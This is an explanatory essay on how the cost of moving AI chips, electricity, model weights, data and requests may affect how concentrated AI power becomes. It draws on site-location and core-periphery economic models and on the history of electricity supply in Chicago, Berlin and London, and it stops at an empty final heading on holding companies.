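# Does the cost of moving compute, weights and data determine how concentrated AI power becomes?

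## What is moved, what moving it costs, and what concentration means

The most capable AI models run on many thousands of specialised computer chips in data centres, buildings that supply the chips with electricity, cooling and network connections. "Compute" means both the processing these chips do and the capacity to do it. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the cost of building and equipping a single data-centre campus in Texas, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, at $32 billion. Few organisations can spend that much, and those that can may end up deciding who else gets to use the best models.

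How concentrated AI power becomes may depend partly on transport cost, which includes delay and legal obstacles as well as the price of moving something. Lower transport cost could increase or reduce concentration. If a request from Nairobi reaches a data centre in Texas for almost nothing, one centre can serve the whole world, and a Kenyan rival loses the protection that distance used to give. But the same cheap connection lets a firm in Nairobi rent chips in Texas, or download a finished model and run it at home, without building a data centre like the one in Abilene. Expensive transport protects local producers, but it also cuts off places that lack their own chips or power. The effect may differ for each thing that moves, since chips can be flown across oceans and replies sent through cables, while electricity is hardly ever transmitted that far.

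### Training, inference and the network

An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training is the computation that sets them. Computers run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. Epoch AI calculates that training xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model (one among the most capable at a given time), would have taken about 400,000 years on a 2024 iPad Pro. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can do it.

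Distance from the user matters more for inference than for training. Inference consists of many small jobs for people who may be anywhere, while training is one very large job, and no customer is waiting for an answer while it runs.

How quickly data moves over a network depends on the connection's bandwidth, which is the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency, which is the delay before a signal sent from one end arrives at the other. A lorry full of hard drives has high bandwidth but also very high latency. Engineers can add bandwidth by laying more fibre, but they cannot reduce latency below the limit set by the speed of light in glass. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space, so each kilometre adds 5 microseconds. Texas and Tokyo are roughly 10,000 km apart, so a signal takes about 50 milliseconds each way, or 100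 milliseconds for a question and its answer. Actual delays are somewhat longer because cables do not run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay.

### Chips and electricity

Air freight adds very little to the price of AI chips because they are worth so much per kilogram. NVIDIA, the leading designer, sells them in cabinets, called racks, of 72 chips. NetBox Labs' catalogue entry *NVIDIA DGX GB300* lists the weight of one rack as 1,360 kg. NVIDIA has not confirmed a list price, but an unnamed source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* put it at $6 million to $6.5 million. The STAT Trade Times' *Air cargo spot rates soar in October despite global tonnage dip* (2026) gives the average worldwide price for immediate air freight in late October 2026 as $3.80 per kilogram. At that rate, flying the rack costs about $5,200, less than 0.1% of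 its value. The actual rate may be higher on the route from Asia to North America. John (2026), in *Asia to North America*, reports that AI hardware has made it the hottest route in air cargo while war, fuel costs and tariffs reduce the available space. Even at ten times the average rate, though, freight would add less than 1%. For a smaller system, an eight-chip server, NVIDIA gives a packed weight of 207.6 kg, so air freight at the average rate would cost roughly $100 per chip.

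A rack of this type is harder to run than to ship. It draws 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155, and sheds about 90% of its heat into liquid, according to Lenovo's product guide. An ordinary server room cannot run it, so the owner needs a building with a heavy electrical supply and coolant pipes. The owner also needs permission to have the chips, because American export controls bar some buyers.

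Electricity can instead be sent to the chips over land at a moderate price. O'Connor and Pravettoni (2025), in *Connecting the World*, a briefing for a coalition of energy companies, industrial firms and environmental groups, estimate $3 to $10 per megawatt-hour for each 1,000 km, assuming a long high-voltage direct-current line used at 85% of its capacity. For comparison, generating a megawatt-hour of solar power in India costs about $35. Such lines lose about 3% of the power per 1,000 km, against 7% for the alternating current of ordinary grids. The cost per megawatt-hour rises sharply when a line is used less. On a 4,000 km undersea cable, it is $20–25 for the whole distance at full use and $200–250 at a tenth of full use.

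One rack running all year consumes about 1,180 megawatt-hours, so bringing its power 1,000 km costs between $3,500 and $12,000 annually. Flying the rack to the power plant costs $5,200 once. Both sums are small beside the rack's $6 million price, and electricity stays in place because of time rather than price. Every direct-current line needs a converter station at each end. A pair costs about $1.1 billion, and O'Connor and Pravettoni put the wait for new stations at ten years or more, before adding land purchases and permits. Epoch AI therefore treats available power as the main influence on where AI data centres go, and it expects those in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generation, but half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

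### Computing at a distance, weights and data

A customer can also rent chips and electricity without moving them. The customer sends a program and data to a cloud company, whose machines run the program and send back the results. Under Microsoft Azure's *Bandwidth pricing*, sending data in is free. Taking it out over the internet from North America or Europe is free for the first 100 gigabytes a month and then costs $0.087 per gigabyte, with discounts for volume. These charges are tiny compared with the cost of renting the chips. Distance matters little when a job fits inside one site, but it matters far more when one training run spans several sites, because the machines must keep exchanging updates to keep their copies of the model consistent (synchronisation).

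A supplier, or its government, can switch off rented compute but not imported chips, which are much harder to take back once they are installed in the customer's own building. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) cites export controls and sanctions as proof that outside decisions can restrict access to compute.

Weights are the easiest of the valuable things to move. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, is a one-terabyte file, or eight trillion bits. A link carrying ten billion bits per second (10 Gbps) transfers it in a little over 13 minutes if nothing else shares the line. A home connection a hundredth as fast would take about 22 hours. At Microsoft Azure's list prices, the transfer costs $20 between two of the company's North American regions, $50 from North America to another continent and about $78 out to the public internet.

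Large networks pay far less than that. *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (Boudreau, 2026), an analysis for the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, reports 10 Gbps connections on offer in the most competitive cities for $0.07 a month per megabit per second. At that price the full connection costs $700 a month, and the 13 minutes needed to move the model cost about 21 cents. Prices are higher in some cities. TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing Trends in Asia* gives a typical 2026 price on 100 Gbps connections of $0.26 in Singapore and $0.42 in Taipei. Even at the Taipei price, moving the terabyte would cost under $1.50, and prices for 100 Gbps connections fell by 17% a year between 2023 and 2026 across the cities in Boudreau's comparison.

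When weights stay in one place, it is almost always because the owner keeps them secret or the potential recipient has no machines to run them on, not because moving them is expensive. A one-terabyte model needs several top-end chips just to hold it in memory. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and such models are called open-weight.

Training data is bulkier. A 50-terabyte text collection, fifty times the size of the model above, takes about 11 hours to send at 10 Gbps and costs $2,500 to move from North America to another continent at Microsoft Azure's list price. The time and expense become significant with video, since ten petabytes would take three months over the same link and cost $500,000. But a company moving that much would buy a faster connection and negotiate a discount, and it would need to send each file only once. Where the data describes identifiable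 people, privacy law can restrict transfers more than bandwidth does.

### Requests and replies

A reply of 1,000 words is about six kilobytes of text. At $0.087 per gigabyte, one cent pays for sending about 19,000 such replies, so only delay could force inference to run near its users. Epoch AI argues that it mostly does not. Current frontier models produce about 100 words per second, so the reply takes around ten seconds to generate, and sending the question and answer between Texas and Tokyo adds 100 milliseconds, or 1%. According to Epoch AI, even a data centre on the Moon would add only about two seconds.

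Connected Nation's *From Megabits to Milliseconds*, a white paper from an American broadband non-profit, takes nearly the opposite view. It accepts that electric power determines where training happens, but holds that inference depends on the network, and above all on latency, once AI systems guide robots or overlay images on what a person sees. Arithmetic supports part of this. A robot that needs a new instruction every 10 milliseconds cannot get it from a computer more than 1,000 km away, even if the computing takes no time. Software agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, face a milder version of the problem. A hundred successive look-ups on a server 10,000 km away add ten seconds.

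The disagreement is largely about which uses will matter. Connected Nation's argument depends on a physical application becoming popular, which it expects "at some point", whereas Epoch AI's estimate covers language models as people use them today and is hard to fault for those uses. An operator can also shorten an agent's delays by placing the model near the data the agent uses. Even if robots come to need computers nearby, one company could own all of those computers.

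The figures for all six things, with the main obstacles, are as follows.

| Thing moved | Physical limit | Price or time | Legal obstacle | Source of price or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (one 72-chip rack) | Power and liquid cooling at the destination | About $5,200 by air | Export controls, tariffs | The STAT Trade Times; weight from NetBox Labs |
| Electricity | Losses of about 3% per 1,000 km on direct-current lines | $3–10 per megawatt-hour per 1,000 km; ten years or more for converter stations | Land and building permits | O'Connor and Pravettoni |
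| Computing as a remote service | Latency; synchronisation if one job spans several sites | Data in free; data out $0.087 per gigabyte after the first 100 a month | Export controls, sanctions | Microsoft Azure |
| Weights (1 terabyte) | Bandwidth | 13 minutes at 10 Gbps; $50 from North America to another continent | Trade-secret law, unless the developer publishes them | Microsoft Azure for the price |
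| Training data (50 terabytes) | Bandwidth | 11 hours at 10 Gbps; $2,500 from North America to another continent | Privacy law | Microsoft Azure for the price |
| Requests and replies | Latency of 5 microseconds per km | 100 milliseconds to a server 10,000 km away and back | Privacy law, if they contain personal data | Epoch AI for signal speed |

### AI power and how to measure its concentration

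"AI power" here means the ability to decide who gets frontier models and on what terms, which includes setting the price, forbidding certain uses, and refusing a customer or a whole country. Owning a data centre does not by itself give a company this power. At Abilene, for example, Crusoe develops the campus and OpenAI uses it. Epoch AI notes that outsiders often cannot be sure who is using the compute in a finished data centre.

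Concentration therefore needs more than one measure. Site concentration is the degree to which computing capacity is in few places. Ownership concentration is the degree to which few organisations control capacity or frontier models, wherever the machines are. Concentration by country falls between the two, and it matters because governments make the rules for machines in their territory.

The same yardstick serves for all of these. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to describe markets, is the sum of the squared shares:

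H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first participant's fraction of the total, and n is the number of participants. The score is 1 when one participant has everything and 1/n when all n have equal shares. Squaring makes large shares count for more than small ones, so a two-member market scores 0.82 when split 90–10 and 0.5 when split 50–50.

If one company owns ten data centres of equal size, the index is 0.1 by site (ten times 0.1²) and 1 by owner. If six of them are in one country, three in a second and one in a third, the index by country is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.46. If ten companies instead each own a tenth of the chips in a single building, the index is 1 by site and 0.1 by owner. A fall in transport costs could raise or lower either the site index or the owner index without changing the other.

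Public debate often confuses where computing capacity is located with who owns it. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports a worldwide census of chips for hire in public clouds, which found most of the advanced capacity in a few countries, labelled the "Compute North". Countries in the "Compute South" have machines suited mainly to running finished models, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no significant capacity. India's government and the European Commission have responded to dependence on foreign capacity by calling for domestic data centres, but these may still have foreign operators. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that a government can claim jurisdiction over a site without gaining control of the equipment or data in it. A country could therefore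 host many data centres and still have little say over who uses the models that run there.

Chips and models can have different owners, so ownership of one can be more concentrated than ownership of the other. If ten companies hold equal amounts of compute but only one has a frontier model and keeps its weights secret, the index is 0.1 for capacity and 1 for frontier models. The second figure reflects how many suppliers a customer can choose from. If that company published the weights, all ten could offer the model on their own terms, even though the ownership of the chips would be unchanged.

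## When cheaper transport concentrates production: two economic models

Economists have two standard models in which cheaper transport leaves production in fewer places. The older one calculates how many sites a company should build to serve a territory at the lowest cost. The newer one, the core-periphery model, describes a whole economy with two regions and gives the conditions under which industry gathers in one of them.

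### The best number of sites

When a company has customers across a wide territory, each site it opens adds a fixed cost, F, regardless of how much the site produces, but having fewer sites means longer deliveries. Watkins's *The Optimum Market Area*, a teaching page from San José State University, uses the example of grain stores in Kansas. One giant store might cost less to run than many small ones, but most farmers would have to haul their wheat a long way to reach it.

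Suppose that customers live evenly across an area A and buy D units a year in total, and that carrying one unit one kilometre costs t. If the company opens n sites, each serves an area of A/n. The average delivery distance is proportional to the square root of that area, because a district with four times the area is only twice as wide. The constant of proportion, c, depends on the district's shape. In a circle the average customer lives two-thirds of the way from the centre to the edge, which makes c about 0.38. Hexagons, which fit together without gaps, give almost the same figure. The company's total cost per year is then:

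C = nF + c·t·D·√(A/n)

One more site costs F. It saves roughly c·t·D·√A / (2n^(3/2)) on deliveries, which is the rate at which the delivery term falls as n rises. The company should keep adding sites until that saving has shrunk to F. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the cheapest number, n*:

n* = (c·t·D·√A / 2F)^(2/3)

Suppose a site costs $1 million a year and delivering everything from a single site would cost $2 billion a year. This single-site delivery cost is c·t·D·√A, so in millions of dollars the formula gives (2,000/2)^(2/3), or 100 sites. The sites cost $100 million a year and the deliveries $200 million. If t halves, the best number of sites and the total cost both fall by 37%, to 63 sites and $189 million. If t falls to a thousandth, the company needs only one site.

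Growing demand, by contrast, increases the number of sites. Since t and D appear in the formula only as a product, doubling demand cancels out halving t, and the company still has 100 sites. If demand grows faster than transport costs fall, the industry will keep opening new sites.

The 37% figure also depends on treating F as a lump sum. Watkins instead assumes that production costs rise with the two-thirds power of output, so a plant with eight times the output costs four times as much to run. The benefit of size then fades more slowly as a plant grows, and halving t makes the best service area 2.3 times as large and cuts the number of sites by 56%.

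A limit on the size of each site can stop cheaper transport from reducing the number of sites. If no site has enough power to produce more than K units a year, the company needs at least D/K sites, whatever t is. In the example, if each site could handle at most a fiftieth of the demand, the company would need at least 50. It would reach that number once t had fallen by about 65%, and further falls would close no more sites. If no site could draw more than one gigawatt, the 30 gigawatts at the top of Epoch AI's forecast for American AI data centres would require at least 30 sites, even if transport were free. They could all be in one state if its grid could supply them, because the limit doesn't affect how far apart the sites are.

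Real customers are spread unevenly. In *Optimal design of spatial distribution networks*, Gastner and Newman worked out how to place a fixed number of facilities to minimise people's average distance to the nearest one. The best density of facilities rises with the two-thirds power of population density, so a district with eight times as many people per square kilometre should have four times as many facilities. When they used a computer to place 5,000 facilities across the mainland United States from census data, the exponent was 0.663. This confirms the mathematics, but it is not evidence of how companies behave. *Scaling laws between population and facility densities* reports that the exponent for actual facilities varies widely by type. It explains the variation with a model in which public facilities have an exponent of two-thirds and profit-seeking ones an exponent of 1. With an exponent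 of 1, every facility serves the same number of people, so businesses put a larger share of their sites in dense areas than a planner minimising travel would.

### The core-periphery model

The site calculation takes the customers' locations as given. But a new factory's workers are customers too, and they may move to be near it. In *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography*, Krugman (1991) built this feedback into a model of an economy with two regions. Farmers cannot leave their land, and half of them live in each region. Factory workers move to whichever region offers the higher real wage (what the wage can buy). Each manufacturing firm makes its own variety of product and has a fixed cost, so its average cost falls as it produces more (increasing returns). Each firm therefore makes everything in one place and ships some of it to the other region.

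Shipping uses up part of the goods, much as an iceberg melts on its way. The firm must send T units for one to arrive. If T is 1.5, a third of every shipment is lost, and buyers in the other region pay one and a half times the local price. If T is 1, transport is free. Krugman's paper instead uses the fraction that arrives, but later authors mostly count the units sent.

Two effects encourage industry to concentrate in one region. Firms prefer the region with more customers because they ship less of their output, which lets them pay higher wages (the market-access effect). Workers prefer the region with more firms because the same wage buys more when fewer goods carry a transport charge (the cost-of-living effect). These effects reinforce each other, since arriving workers attract firms and arriving firms attract workers. The competition effect encourages industry to spread out. Firms in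 the crowded region share their local customers with many rivals, while a firm in the emptier region can sell to the farmers there with little competition, because transport costs make imports expensive.

Cheaper transport weakens all three effects, but the competition effect fastest. Krugman sketches how cheaper transport might have helped concentrate manufacturing in the United States. In the early nineteenth century most people farmed and transport was expensive, so small towns made what the surrounding countryside needed. Canals and railways then cut transport costs while factories made large-scale production cheaper, and manufacturing gathered in a few regions. A slight head start could determine which regions those were.

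The outcome depends on two thresholds for T, the break point and the sustain point. Below the break point, an even split between the regions is unstable because if a few workers move, real wages rise in the region they move to, and others follow. Above the sustain point, full concentration cannot last, because a worker who left the core for the empty region would earn a higher real wage there.

Currie and Kubin (2003), in *Chaos in the Core-Periphery Model*, give formulas for both. The thresholds depend on the share of income that people spend on manufactures, μ, and on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between varieties. With an elasticity of 5, a firm that raises its price by 1% sells about 5% less. The break point is:

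T(break) = [(1+μ)(σ(1+μ) − 1) / ((1−μ)(σ(1−μ) − 1))]^(1/(σ−1))

In the textbook case, the elasticity is 5 and the share is 0.4, so the expression in square brackets is (1.4 × 6)/(0.6 × 2) = 7. Its fourth root is 1.63.

To find the sustain point, suppose that all manufacturing is in one region. That region receives 70% of all income: the 40% that people spend on manufactures, plus half of the 60% they spend on food. The other region receives 30%. The real wage that a firm could pay in the empty region, as a fraction of the wage in the core and raised to the fifth power, is:

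0.7/T⁶ + 0.3·T²

The term 0.7/T⁶ reflects sales to the core, which shrink as transport becomes more expensive. The term 0.3·T² reflects sales to nearby farmers, which grow as higher transport costs protect the firm from imports. Workers stay in the core while the sum of the two terms is below 1, and the sum reaches 1 when T is about 1.81. The formula gives the following results for several values of T.

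| T | Change in real wage for the first worker to leave the core | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | −0.7% | Concentration only |
| 1.05 | −3.1% | Concentration only |
| 1.28 | −8.2% | Concentration only |
| 1.50 | −5.9% | Concentration only |
| 1.70 | −2.2% | Concentration or an even split |
| 2.00 | +3.9% | Even split only |

When T is between 1.63 and 1.81, the distribution of industry depends on how it was distributed before. If industry starts out evenly split and T falls from 2 to 1.7, it stays evenly split. It concentrates in one region only when T falls below 1.63. If T later rises back to 1.7, industry stays concentrated, because T is still below the sustain point. A temporary fall in transport costs can therefore concentrate industry permanently.

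A larger manufacturing share raises both thresholds, and so does a lower elasticity, which in this model goes with stronger economies of scale. Concentration then begins while transport is still quite expensive. If σ(1−μ) is less than 1, industry concentrates at any transport cost. With an elasticity of 5, this happens only if people spend more than 80% of their income on manufactures.

### Very cheap transport and crowding

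Workers lose the most by leaving the core when transport costs are moderate. Leaving lowers a worker's real wage by 8.2% when T is 1.28 but only 0.7% when T is 1.01, and location makes no difference when transport is free. Krugman's model has no rents, but if crowding made life in the core 1% more expensive, that would outweigh the core's advantage when T is 1.01 but not when it is 1.28. As transport costs fall from a high level, industry might therefore concentrate, then spread out again as they fall further.

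Several economists have built models that include this kind of crowding. Elhanan Helpman, in *The Size of Regions* (1998), replaced the immobile farmers with a fixed supply of housing. Cheap transport then favours dispersion, because people can live where housing is cheap and have goods sent to them. In Diego Puga's *The Rise and Fall of Regional Inequalities* (1999), the crowding comes from competition for labour. If workers cannot migrate, wages rise in the core until firms do better by moving to the region with lower wages and shipping from there. Masahisa Fujita, Krugman and Anthony Venables describe a similar sequence for rich and poor countries in their textbook *The Spatial Economy* (1999).

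Industry that leaves a crowded core may not go far. *Spatial Scale of Agglomeration and Dispersion* (2019) treats expensive housing as a "local" force, meaning that it affects only the people who live where housing is expensive. They move a short distance to somewhere cheaper, where they can still benefit from the core. This produces a single dominant centre with a thinner fringe around it.

### Criticisms of the core-periphery model

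The world has more than two regions, and they are not identical. Barbero and Zofío (2012), in *The multiregional core-periphery model*, kept the textbook elasticity and share but used four regions. When the regions form a ring, industry can stay concentrated in one of them only up to T = 1.39. This figure is not directly comparable with 1.81, because T in the ring is the cost of a set distance and compounds over longer ones. At the threshold, a firm has to send about 2.5 units to the opposite side of the ring for one to arrive. Above it, industry first spreads to the region farthest from the core. If one region is instead the hub of a star, and the others trade only through it, the hub can keep all the industry at higher transport costs. Barbero and Zofío also found a range of transport costs in which no pattern is stable. Cheap transport still favours concentration in these versions, but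 the thresholds of 1.63 and 1.81 apply only to the two-region case.

Newer models deal with this criticism more fully. Kleinman, Liu and Redding, in *The Linear Algebra of Economic Geography Models*, describe "quantitative spatial models", which include many different places and a detailed geography of trade costs. Economists can use them to estimate how a change would affect actual places.

Currie and Kubin object to the standard model's assumption that workers move continuously and wages adjust as they go. If workers instead move in batches, say once a year, too many may move at once. The split between the regions can then swing back and forth, or vary chaotically, without ever settling. The objection is weaker if people move slowly, because small batches do not overshoot. It probably also matters less for data centres than for workers, because an owner who has spent years on a building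 will not relocate it after one bad year.

The model also takes the manufacturing share as given, although that share largely determines whether industry concentrates. *Economic Geography and Structural Change* (2024) removes this assumption by determining the share within the model.

A more serious limitation for AI, which Krugman acknowledges, is that the model does not explain "the localization of particular industries". It explains why manufacturing in general might gather in one region, but not why carpet makers would gather in Dalton, Georgia. Economists usually explain such clusters by agglomeration, the tendency of firms to locate near one another because this lowers their costs or raises their sales. Since Alfred Marshall, they have pointed to shared pools of skilled workers, specialised local suppliers and ideas that pass between neighbouring firms. Krugman left these out partly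 because nobody knows how far ideas spread, whereas transport costs give distance a definite role in the model.

### How well the models fit AI

Unlike a carmaker shipping a car, a developer that sends its weights to a second site keeps the original. The second site needs its own building, chips and power, but not another training run, so F in the site calculation should include the building and leave out training. The calculation also fits inference much better than training, because a training run does not need to be near customers.

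Iceberg costs are also a poor match because they rise with the value of the goods, whereas sending a terabyte costs the same whether the file holds a frontier model or random numbers. If we still express the cost of flying a $6 million rack, about $5,200, as an iceberg cost, T is 1.0009. The core has almost no advantage when T is this close to 1, so a value far below the textbook break point is weak evidence for extreme concentration. A worker who left the core of the textbook economy would lose less than 0.1% of their real wage, and a small difference in electricity prices could easily outweigh that.

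Legal obstacles can be much larger. An export ban makes T infinite for the buyers it covers. At very high transport costs, the core-periphery model predicts production in both regions, but it assumes that both regions can make the goods. A country that cannot make advanced chips may go without them.

The site calculation can include electricity as the limit K, but the core-periphery model has no counterpart to it. Krugman's immobile farmers are customers, who keep firms nearby when transport is expensive but lose that influence as it gets cheaper. Electricity, by contrast, is an immobile input, and it attracts data centres more strongly as sending answers gets cheaper, because operators then lose little by building far from their users. The result is a few large sites if a few places have abundant power, and many scattered ones if every good location has only a little.

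The feedback in Krugman's model also depends on workers moving with the industry and spending their income locally. The manufacturing share is both the share of income that people spend on manufactures and the share that goes to these workers. Data centres employ few people relative to what they cost, so a new one adds little to local spending. If the share were 5% instead of 40%, with the same elasticity, the break point would fall from 1.63 to 1.06. Something other than workers' spending must therefore explain why data centres cluster in Northern Virginia.

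### Sites and owners

Neither model determines how many owners there are. The site calculation assumes a single company. If eight equal companies each served an eighth of the customers across the same territory, each would build 25 sites, a quarter of the single company's 100, for a total of 200. Halving t would reduce the total to 126, but there would still be eight owners. With sites of equal size, the Herfindahl index would rise from 0.005 to 0.008 by site and stay at 0.125 by owner. In the core-periphery model, the total number of firms is the same whether industry is spread out or concentrated, so all manufacturing can move into one region without any firm buying another or going out of business.

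Oberfield, Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues (2024) treat plants and firms separately in *Plants in Space*. In their model, some firms are more productive than others, and each can open many plants, but every extra plant makes the firm harder to manage and so less productive. The researchers simulated an improvement in transport equivalent to shortening every journey by about two-thirds. Firms ran fewer plants in most of the places where they already operated and opened plants in new places. Total sales rose for the least productive firms and fell for the most productive. Small firms gained because each plant could reach more customers, so they could enter new markets without paying for as many sites. The total number of plants fell in rich and poor areas but rose in middle-income ones, where many small firms arrived.

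Better management technology had the opposite effect on ownership. When Oberfield and colleagues made many plants easier to run in their model, sales shifted to the more productive firms, and the least productive firms left every market. A company might therefore come to dominate an industry because it can manage many sites well, even as cheaper transport helps its smaller rivals.

How far this applies to AI is uncertain. Oberfield and colleagues chose the numbers in their simulations to make the forces easy to see, and they held wages, rents and the set of firms fixed. Their data on American businesses support the model's predictions about where large and small firms put their plants, but they did not test what happens when transport gets cheaper. The model suits industries such as retail, where transport is expensive and firms have many plants, better than AI, where sending an answer across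 an ocean costs a tiny fraction of a cent. It also leaves out any cost like that of training a frontier model, which a small firm would have to pay before it had anything to sell.

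## Electricity supply in the United States and Europe, 1882 to 1935

In the early decades of electricity supply, transmission became far cheaper and generation moved into fewer places. In 1882 a power station could serve only its own neighbourhood. By 1930 high-voltage lines crossed whole regions, and three financial groups controlled about half of American generation. These groups grew as the lines spread, but the lines were only part of the reason the groups became so large.

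### From a one-mile radius to regional lines

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York opened in September 1882 with 59 customers, who paid about 24 cents per kilowatt-hour. It was the first central power station in the United States. The usual alternative was a generator in the basement of a large building. One big generator produced power more cheaply than many small ones, but Edison's stations could serve only customers within about a mile.

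Cudahy and Henderson (2005), in *From Insull to Enron*, a legal history of the industry, attribute this limit to low voltage. Edison's system used direct current at the 100 volts that his lamps needed. The power a wire carries is the voltage times the current, and the power it loses as heat is the square of the current times the wire's resistance. Sending 10 kilowatts at 100 volts takes 100 amps, so a wire with a resistance of 0.1 ohms loses 1,000 watts, or 10%. At 2,300 volts, the same 10 kilowatts takes 4.3 amps, and the wire loses less than 2 watts. Multiplying the voltage by 23 divides the loss by 529 (23²), so a company can use much longer wires.

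Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, made high voltages practical because a transformer can raise its voltage for the journey and lower it again near the customer. George Westinghouse built an alternating-current system to rival Edison's, while Edison argued that high voltages were too dangerous for most consumers. In 1896 a hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls began supplying Buffalo, more than 20 miles away.

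Samuel Insull, once Edison's private secretary, used both alternating and direct current in Chicago. In 1892 he became president of Chicago Edison, one of thirty central-station companies in the city. Its Harrison Street station, which opened in 1894 with a capacity of 16,400 kilowatts, was by far the largest in the world. From there Insull sent alternating current at 2,300 volts to a smaller plant on the Near South Side, where a rotary converter turned it into direct current for local customers. This worked so well that he began building substations that only converted power from the large plants. By 1911 his Fisk Street station had ten turbines of 12,000 kilowatts each, together more than seven times the original capacity of Harrison Street.

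Cheaper delivery should lead to fewer and larger plants, according to the calculation of the best number of sites. But steam turbines were also replacing piston engines, and the fuel needed per kilowatt-hour fell by 78% between 1902 and 1932. Large plants were getting cheaper to run just as longer lines let them reach enough customers, so the shift to fewer and larger plants was not due to cheaper transmission alone.

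### Load factor and diversity

Longer lines also let one company combine customers who needed power at different times. Electricity was hard to store, so a supplier had to own enough generators to meet peak demand, and that equipment cost far more than the fuel. In 1894, Insull learned how to measure the problem from Arthur Wright, manager of the municipal electricity works in Brighton, England. Wright used a meter that recorded each customer's peak demand as well as their total use.

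The load factor is average demand divided by peak demand. Suppose a district's lamps need 1,000 kilowatts for four hours every evening and nothing at other times. They use 4,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 167 kilowatts, so the load factor is 17%. A tram company needs 1,000 kilowatts for eight hours in the daytime. It uses 8,000 kilowatt-hours, so its load factor is 33%. If a kilowatt of capacity costs 10 cents a day, the results are as follows.

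| Arrangement | Capacity needed | Energy per day | Load factor | Capacity cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station for lamps only | 1,000 kW | 4,000 kWh | 17% | 2.5 cents |
| Station for trams only | 1,000 kW | 8,000 kWh | 33% | 1.25 cents |
| One station for both | 1,000 kW | 12,000 kWh | 50% | 0.83 cents |

Two separate stations would cost $200 a day, or 1.67 cents per kilowatt-hour, so sharing one halves the cost of capacity. The saving depends on customers' demand peaking at different times, which is called diversity of demand. If the trams also ran at full power in the evening, the shared station would need 2,000 kilowatts of capacity, and sharing would save nothing on that capacity.

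In practice, customers' peaks partly overlap. *The Development Of The Central Station*, a text of the period, gives Chicago Edison's load factor as about 48% on 20 December 1897. To raise it, Insull sought the business of Chicago's street and elevated railways, which generated their own power and used three times as much energy as all his customers combined. In 1902 he agreed to supply the Lake Street Elevated at a very low price, because the railway would mostly use machines that otherwise stood idle until evening. By 1908 railways accounted for two-thirds of his load. Cudahy and Henderson report that the company's price per kilowatt-hour fell from 20 cents in 1892 to 2.5 cents in 1909.

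Diversity favours a large network, but the network need not have a single owner. Two companies with different customers could get much of the same saving by connecting their lines and selling each other spare power. Insull got his monopoly partly by other means. He bought Chicago Edison's second-largest competitor soon after he arrived, and its largest in 1893. Later, city politicians chartered another competitor, Commonwealth Electric, after he refused to pay them not to. But he had quietly acquired exclusive rights to buy from every American maker of electrical equipment, so Commonwealth could not build a station. Insull bought the company for $50,000, along with its fifty-year right to operate. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, he had a "virtual monopoly" of central-station service within ten years of his arrival.

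### State regulation

Insull thought competition between electricity companies duplicated expensive plants and wires and frightened investors. In 1898 he proposed to the industry's trade association that each area should have one supplier, with the state holding its prices to cost plus a reasonable profit. Few of his colleagues agreed until towns began building their own power plants in large numbers. There were 400 municipal companies in 1896 and more than 1,250 a decade later. The industry came to prefer regulation to public ownership. Wisconsin brought electricity companies under a state commission in 1907, and within a few years more than thirty states had laws regulating utilities.

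These laws limited a local monopolist's prices but protected its monopoly. The usual justification is that electricity supply was a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Bradley (1996), in *The Origins of Political Electricity*, rejects this and attributes government intervention to opportunism by businesses and politicians. There is evidence for both views in Chicago. Costs fell as the network grew, but the utilities lobbied for regulation, and Insull owed his long franchise to politicians who had hoped to extort money from him.

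### Chicago, Berlin and London

European cities had access to similar machines. In *Networks of power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes compared electrification in Chicago, Berlin and London. He argued that technology dominated in Chicago, politics dominated in London, and Berlin coordinated the two.

In Berlin, one private company supplied most of the city under a contract that gave the municipality a share of its revenue and the right to buy it out, which the city did in 1915. London had a high-voltage station before Berlin or Chicago. Around 1890 the engineer Sebastian de Ferranti built a plant at Deptford, on the Thames, to send alternating current to central London at 10,000 volts. The plant suffered technical failures. It also never received the territory Ferranti had designed it to serve, because the government had divided London among competing suppliers. Parliament had given local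 authorities a say over suppliers in their districts and the right to buy them out after a fixed period, and many districts wanted their own supplier. By the First World War, Greater London had about 65 suppliers and 70 power stations. If all the suppliers had been the same size, the Herfindahl index by owner would have been 0.015, compared with close to 1 in Chicago.

*Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system (2020)*, an essay on the book, attributes the differences between the cities to local autonomy, legal jurisdiction and cultural attitudes. Tulane Law School's *What's Old Is New Again* draws on Hughes to present Berlin as the leader in electricity before the war, despite its reputation as the more backward and autocratic city, so London's fragmentation was not a sign of good government. Spinuzzi (2004) objects that Hughes should not have separated technology from politics.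 Insull's dealings with the Chicago council support this objection, since politics helped build the system that Hughes uses to illustrate the dominance of technology. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to argue that high-voltage transmission alone leads to a single owner.

Britain later connected its power stations without merging their owners. Under an Act of 1926, a new public body, the Central Electricity Board, built a national grid, bought power from the most efficient stations and resold it to local suppliers. Companies and town councils kept the stations they owned, but generation could then be concentrated in fewer plants, and the whole country could share the benefit of diversity in demand.

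### Holding companies and layered finance

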